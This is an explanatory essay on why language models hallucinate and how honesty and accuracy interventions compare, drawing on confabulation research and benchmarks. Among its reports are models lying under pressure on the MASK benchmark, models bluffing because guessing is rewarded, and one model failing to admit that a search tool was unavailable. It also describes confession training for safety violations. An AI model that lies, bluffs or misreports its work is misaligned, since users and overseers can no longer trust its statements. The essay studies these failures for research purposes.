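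Stakes seem to matter in conversation as well. Upadhye and colleagues had readers correct transcripts of real speech and compared their corrections with the speakers' own. Speakers were less likely to repair a word when the context made the readers' correction easy to guess. One explanation is that speakers don't bother to fix errors that listeners can fix for themselves.

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue can fall silent in a way that a model can't. They stop partly because they have no sounds to pronounce. But even when a wrong word such as "Congress" comes to mind with all its sounds, they don't say it, because they know it isn't the word they want. People can override this check, as Brown and McNeill's students did when the experimenters asked them to guess.

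### Patients who don't stop

Patients who confabulate show what can happen when human checks fail. One of the neurologist Armin Schnider's patients insisted on going home to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. This is spontaneous confabulation, which patients produce without being asked a question and sometimes act on. Michael Kopelman (1987) distinguished it from provoked confabulation, a brief error in response to a question, and found that healthy people make errors similar to the provoked kind when their memory of a story has faded. A chatbot's wrong answer looks more like a provoked confabulation.

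One theory, from Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice (1996), is that people remember an event by forming a description of what they are looking for, retrieving candidate memories and rejecting those that don't fit. In this theory, damage to the frontal lobes can impair these steps, so that a patient accepts the first thing that comes to mind.

Schnider instead argues that confabulating patients can't tell which memories belong to the present. In one of his tests, patients looked at a series of pictures and said which ones had already appeared. They then saw the same pictures again and had to say which ones had already appeared in this second series. Spontaneous confabulators made many more false identifications the second time, while other patients with poor memory did not. Schnider's explanation fits the woman with the baby well, but it fits less well with a study by Morris Moscovitch and Brenda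 Melo (1997), in which patients also confabulated about historical events they had not lived through.

A third theory adds motivation. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues found that patients' confabulations often made their situation sound more pleasant than it was. Ana Bajo, Simon Fleminger and Kopelman (2010) found that confabulations were emotional but not always pleasant, so motivation may influence what patients say without being the reason they confabulate.

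Language models most resemble the patients in the first theory, because both give plausible answers without checking them adequately. The patients have lost a check that once worked, though, whereas a language model acquires one only if training provides it. Models also mix up times, for example by naming a former office-holder whom their training text describes as current. But mixing up times can't explain Kalai's three birthdays, since none of those dates was ever right.

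The closest thing a model has to motivation is the reward for guessing, but this makes it more like a student who bluffs than a patient who confabulates. Unlike the patient, the student knows that they don't know the answer. The models that wrote biographies of invented athletes weren't necessarily bluffing, even though their activity marked the names as unfamiliar. Having a signal that researchers can read isn't the same as knowing, and Che and Li's results show that a model's behaviour may depend little on such a signal.

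Confabulating patients resemble language models least in how they fill gaps, though the likeness might seem strongest there. Schnider and colleagues (1996) asked patients about people and things that don't exist, such as "Princess Lolita", and found that spontaneous confabulators had no special tendency to invent an answer. Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009) described a patient who claimed to remember what he had done on 13 March 1985. They reported the case because it was unusual. Most confabulating patients, like healthy people, say "I don't know" to such questions.

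## Which honesty interventions suit which kind of error

Whether an honesty intervention works depends on what caused the error. Patients who confabulate say false things without lying, and so do most models that hallucinate. Training a model to be honest can stop it from asserting something that conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks or correct a falsehood the model has learned.

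### Honesty and accuracy

Many tests of honesty actually measure accuracy, so models that know more look more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that the listener will accept it as true, and inaccuracy as a false belief.

Researchers disagree about whether models believe anything, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Testing a model takes three steps:

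1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. If there are only two possible answers, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Have another language model extract what each reply asserts, and compare the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers.

If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief by this definition, and its statement doesn't count as a lie.

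Among ten well-known models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the second correlation may come from how the benchmark counts lies, because larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently and so have more beliefs to contradict.

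Few of the errors in this field are lies by these definitions. A model that states a falsehood from its training data is inaccurate but honest. Random sampling can make a statement differ from the model's usual answer without any intent to mislead. A recall failure usually counts as an honest mistake too. If a model stores "Oasis" but answers "The Stone Roses" to every neutral question, then by these definitions it believes "The Stone Roses".

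Guessing is the hardest case. A model that gives a random birthday has no belief that its answer could contradict, so the benchmark wouldn't count it as a lie. But stating the date without hedging implies knowledge the model doesn't have, which is why people object to bluffing even when the bluffer happens to be right.

The differences matter because each kind of error needs a different technical remedy. They also matter morally, since we don't blame people for slips of the tongue or sincere mistakes the way we do for lies.

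| Kind of error | Possible remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Lower temperature, or a vote over several answers | Makes an error permanent if the wrong answer is the most probable |
| Recall failure | Thinking, or a better prompt | Thinking can also bring up false facts |
| Missing fact | Search, or further training | The model may misreport what it finds |
| Stored falsehood | Corrected training data, or search | The model may give no sign of doubt |
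| Guessing | Training to decline, or stated uncertainty | Declining also removes right answers |
| Lying under pressure | An honesty instruction, or steering | Adds no knowledge |

### Remedies for noise, failed recall and missing facts

Voting across repeated attempts works when the right answer is already the most probable one. If a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 90% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 99% of the time. If it picks the right one only 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 16%.

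Current models still make errors that voting should fix. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best score was 92.4%. The standard is demanding, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 90% chance of giving a hundred right answers in a row. Voting helps much less on harder questions. In the cueing study, taking the most common of 16 answers gained one model only 1.6 percentage points over greedy decoding.

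Thinking is the best-supported remedy for recall failures. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't otherwise recall. A better prompt can also help. Simhi and colleagues induced errors on facts that models knew, and an instruction to be factual corrected up to half of those errors.

But thinking can increase the number of wrong answers even as it improves recall. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which thinking raised hallucination rates or made models less willing to decline. For example, a hypothetical model might get 40 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 40. With thinking, it might get 50 right, get 40 wrong and decline 10. Fan and colleagues found that thinking reduced hallucinations in the long conversations they studied, although more thinking didn't always reduce them further.

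Search suits missing facts because it puts the answer into the model's input. With web search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, which is near the ceiling because about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. Longer answers are harder to get right. On HalluHard, search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%. Many of the remaining errors cite a suitable source but add details not found in it. In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

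Search also depends on the model detecting when it needs to look something up. Yona and colleagues distinguish this control problem from the storage problem, which search largely solves. If a model is highly confident in a wrong answer, nothing prompts it to search, and if it does search, it may still give its own answer more weight than the source. A developer can make the model search every time, but this wastes searches on questions it can already answer correctly.

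Further training can also add missing facts, but it can damage old ones. Kaplan and colleagues reduced that damage from about 15 percentage points to about 2 by penalising changes to the model's earlier answers.

The evidence on correcting false training data is thinner. Lee and colleagues cut their largest model's error rate from 33.3% to 18.3% by training it further on Wikipedia, but the gain may have come partly from adding facts or strengthening weakly learned ones, as well as from replacing falsehoods. Correcting the data is still the most direct remedy for a stored falsehood, since more faithful recall would only make the model repeat it more reliably.

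### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its activity in a direction associated with true statements while it writes its answer.

Ren and colleagues tested a related method, which trains a small set of added weights to produce the shift. They give the model each training text twice, once with an instruction to be honest ($x^+$) and once with an instruction to be dishonest ($x^-$). With Act for the activity at a chosen layer, the difference between the two and the target for training are

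$$v = \text{Act}(x^+) - \text{Act}(x^-), \qquad r = \text{Act}(x) + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength of the push. Training adjusts the added weights until the model's activity on the plain text *x* comes close to *r*.

The steering method raised honesty scores by 6.6 points in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and by 13.1 points in one with 13 billion. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively, so steering had no consistent advantage over the instruction. Both models are old and small by current standards.

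The difference *v* captures how the model's activity changes between honest and dishonest behaviour, and it contains no information about who played at the Boardwalk club. Steering along *v* can therefore stop a model from contradicting its own belief, but it can't supply a missing fact. If the model has learned something false, steering could help only if the model had also learned the truth.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) tests a newer steering method on the same benchmark. In one of the benchmark's six categories, the prompt gives the model the true facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Any improvement in that category must come from greater honesty, because the model doesn't have to recall the facts.

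Recall failures are a more promising target for steering, since the fact is already in the weights, but the results so far are weak. When Ruscio and Thompson steered models towards the right first token, most of the full answers were still wrong.

Steering has more effect on whether a model answers at all. For example, when Ferrando and colleagues boosted a feature for unknown names, the model declined even a question about a famous player, so steering didn't reliably separate questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

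### What declining to answer costs

Training a model to decline has the same difficulty. GPT-5-mini, which declines often, got 21% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 77% for o4-mini. But declining removes errors without also removing right answers only if the model's confidence scores distinguish the two.

Yona and colleagues call this discrimination and distinguish it from calibration. A model is calibrated if 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which questions to decline. Liu and colleagues describe a similar distinction in psychology, where some measures of discrimination also adjust for how good a person is at the task.

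To show what weak discrimination costs, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. Right answers tended to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped a great deal. The researchers then made the scores almost perfectly calibrated, which relabels them without reversing their order. If the model declines whenever the original score is below a threshold τ, the shares of right and wrong answers that it still gives are

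$$\text{right answers kept} = 1-\tau^{1.8}, \qquad \text{wrong answers kept} = (1-\tau)^{1.3}$$

For 100 questions, these formulas give the following results:

| Threshold τ | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 53 | 10 | 16% |
| 0.71 | 35 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 13 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 0.985 | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |

Yona and colleagues' main result corresponds to a threshold of about 0.71. Wrong answers fall from 25% to 5% of all questions, and the model loses 52% of its right answers (the formulas give 54%).

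The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. About one in eight of the answers the model still gives would be wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would mean losing about 97% of the right answers.

In this simulation, a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. Yona and colleagues found values between 0.70 and 0.85 for this probability in earlier research on factual questions, including an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy. At 0.85, the cut from 25% to 5% would still lose about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher, which is above the value they found for any method on knowledge-heavy questions.

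### The trade-off in current models

The leading models of autumn 2026 may do better than the simulation suggests. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, 68%, but it also got over four times as many wrong.

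Nobody outside Google can see how many right answers Carbon withheld, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. Suppose it would get 75% right if it had to answer every question, which is more than any model on the benchmark has managed. Declining would then have cut its errors from 25% to about 5%, as in the simulation, but withheld only 22% of its right answers, compared with 52% in the simulation. If Carbon would get less than 75% right, it withheld an even smaller share.

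This suggests better discrimination than Yona and colleagues found in the literature, though perhaps only on this benchmark. Some of its specialised questions may be so unfamiliar that a model can easily identify them as ones it can't answer. A model can also have a low error rate mainly because it often declines to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

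Both knowledge and restraint have improved during 2026. When GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57%, the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. The highest accuracy is now 68% and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, although these figures belong to different models. The real gain in accuracy is probably larger, because version 1.1 of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy.

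OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had published "barely any details" about this test, not even the number of questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The test may favour new models, since OpenAI selected conversations in which its earlier models had failed. A new model that made as many errors, but different ones, would also repeat fewer of the flagged errors.

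The same document treats deception separately from hallucination. In one test, OpenAI gives a model a task that requires an unavailable search tool and checks whether the model admits that the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. A missing fact or a recall failure probably doesn't explain the error, because the model's attempt to search has just shown that the tool is unavailable. Training a model to be honest is the right remedy for this kind of error.

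### Stating uncertainty instead of declining

An unsure model can also give its answer with a suitable warning. Suppose it is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. Declining to answer would avoid the 40 errors but also lose the 60 right answers. If it presents every answer as uncertain, the user still gets the right ones and knows to check all 100.

Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty. They want the confidence a model expresses in words to match its internal confidence, which they measure by asking the same question repeatedly. If *c* out of *k* further answers conflict with an answer *A*, the model's confidence in *A* is

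$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{c}{k}$$

Yona and colleagues then estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is, judging only by its wording, and call this its decisiveness, dec(*A*). For a reply with *n* assertions,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} \left|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\right|$$

Suppose a model names the right target for sotorasib in six of ten further answers and a wrong one in the other four. Its confidence in the right target is 0.6. If it states that target so firmly that a reader would think the answer 95% likely to be right, the faithfulness score is 0.65. If it hedges the answer with "probably, but I'm not sure" and a reader takes this to mean 60%, the score is 1.

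A model that hedges everything equally gives the user no information about its confidence, so Yona and colleagues average faithfulness over different levels of confidence. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5 on this measure. The best current models usually score between 0.5 and 0.7, so they still have a lot of room to improve.

Getting a model to express its own uncertainty is easier than eliminating its errors, because the model doesn't have to know which answers are true. But it doesn't make any answer more accurate. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a suitable hedge lowers the count even though the user still receives a false answer. The hedge is useful only if the user notices it and can check the answer.

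Faithful uncertainty also fails to correct confident errors. The Llama model's firm statement that hydrochloric acid gives off "hydrogen gas" was false but faithful, because the model was nearly certain of it. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and arguing that only more knowledge can correct them.

To avoid this particular error, however, the model needed better recall rather than more knowledge, because it could give the right answer under another prompt. The same is true of the other high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found on facts the models could produce.

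Measuring confidence across prompts with different introductions could detect some of these errors. With the same prompt each time, the Llama model would keep answering "hydrogen gas". With varied introductions, it would sometimes answer "hydrogen chloride", and its measured confidence would fall. This would take more computation and still wouldn't detect a falsehood that the model repeats under every wording.

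Training a model to hedge faithfully is difficult too. Developers can train it on examples that include "I'm not sure", but the right examples depend on what the model knows, which changes during training. An example that expresses doubt about a fact the model knows teaches it false uncertainty. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Later stages of training tend to make models overconfident, which can weaken the internal signal that the hedges should express.

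### Confessions and errors that a model can't detect

Models can also be trained to report their own failures after answering, as Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. Yona and colleagues report that models could learn to confess to intentional safety violations, but the ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that training can't make a model report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

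Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. A model that lies can, by definition, give a different answer to a neutral question, so it has something to compare its statement with. A model that has never learned Kalai's birthday has no second answer to compare with its guess, although it could still admit to guessing.

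Recall failures weaken Yona and colleagues' conclusion because the fact that would reveal the error is in the weights. In Calderon and colleagues' test, about three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 couldn't produce even after thinking were stored in its weights. The share would probably be lower for facts more obscure than those on Wikipedia, but the weights still contain the information needed to confess many errors.

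The model also has to be able to use that information when it confesses. This may be possible, because judging a proposed answer is often easier than producing one. In *Inside-Out*, the models' judgements ranked candidate answers better than the probabilities of producing those answers did. But in the cueing study, a model whose answer began with the wrong character was usually more confident in that character than in the right one. Longer reflection may not help, since Liu and colleagues describe reasoning models that reinforced their own errors by reflecting on them.

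A model's failure to confess an error is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the relevant fact, because its second attempt at recall may have failed in the same way as the first. Researchers could test this by using Calderon and colleagues' method to sort a model's errors by whether the fact is stored or missing, then comparing how often it confesses to each kind. If confessions are equally rare for both, storing a fact doesn't help the model detect its mistake. If they are more common for stored facts, better recall should also lead to more honest confessions.
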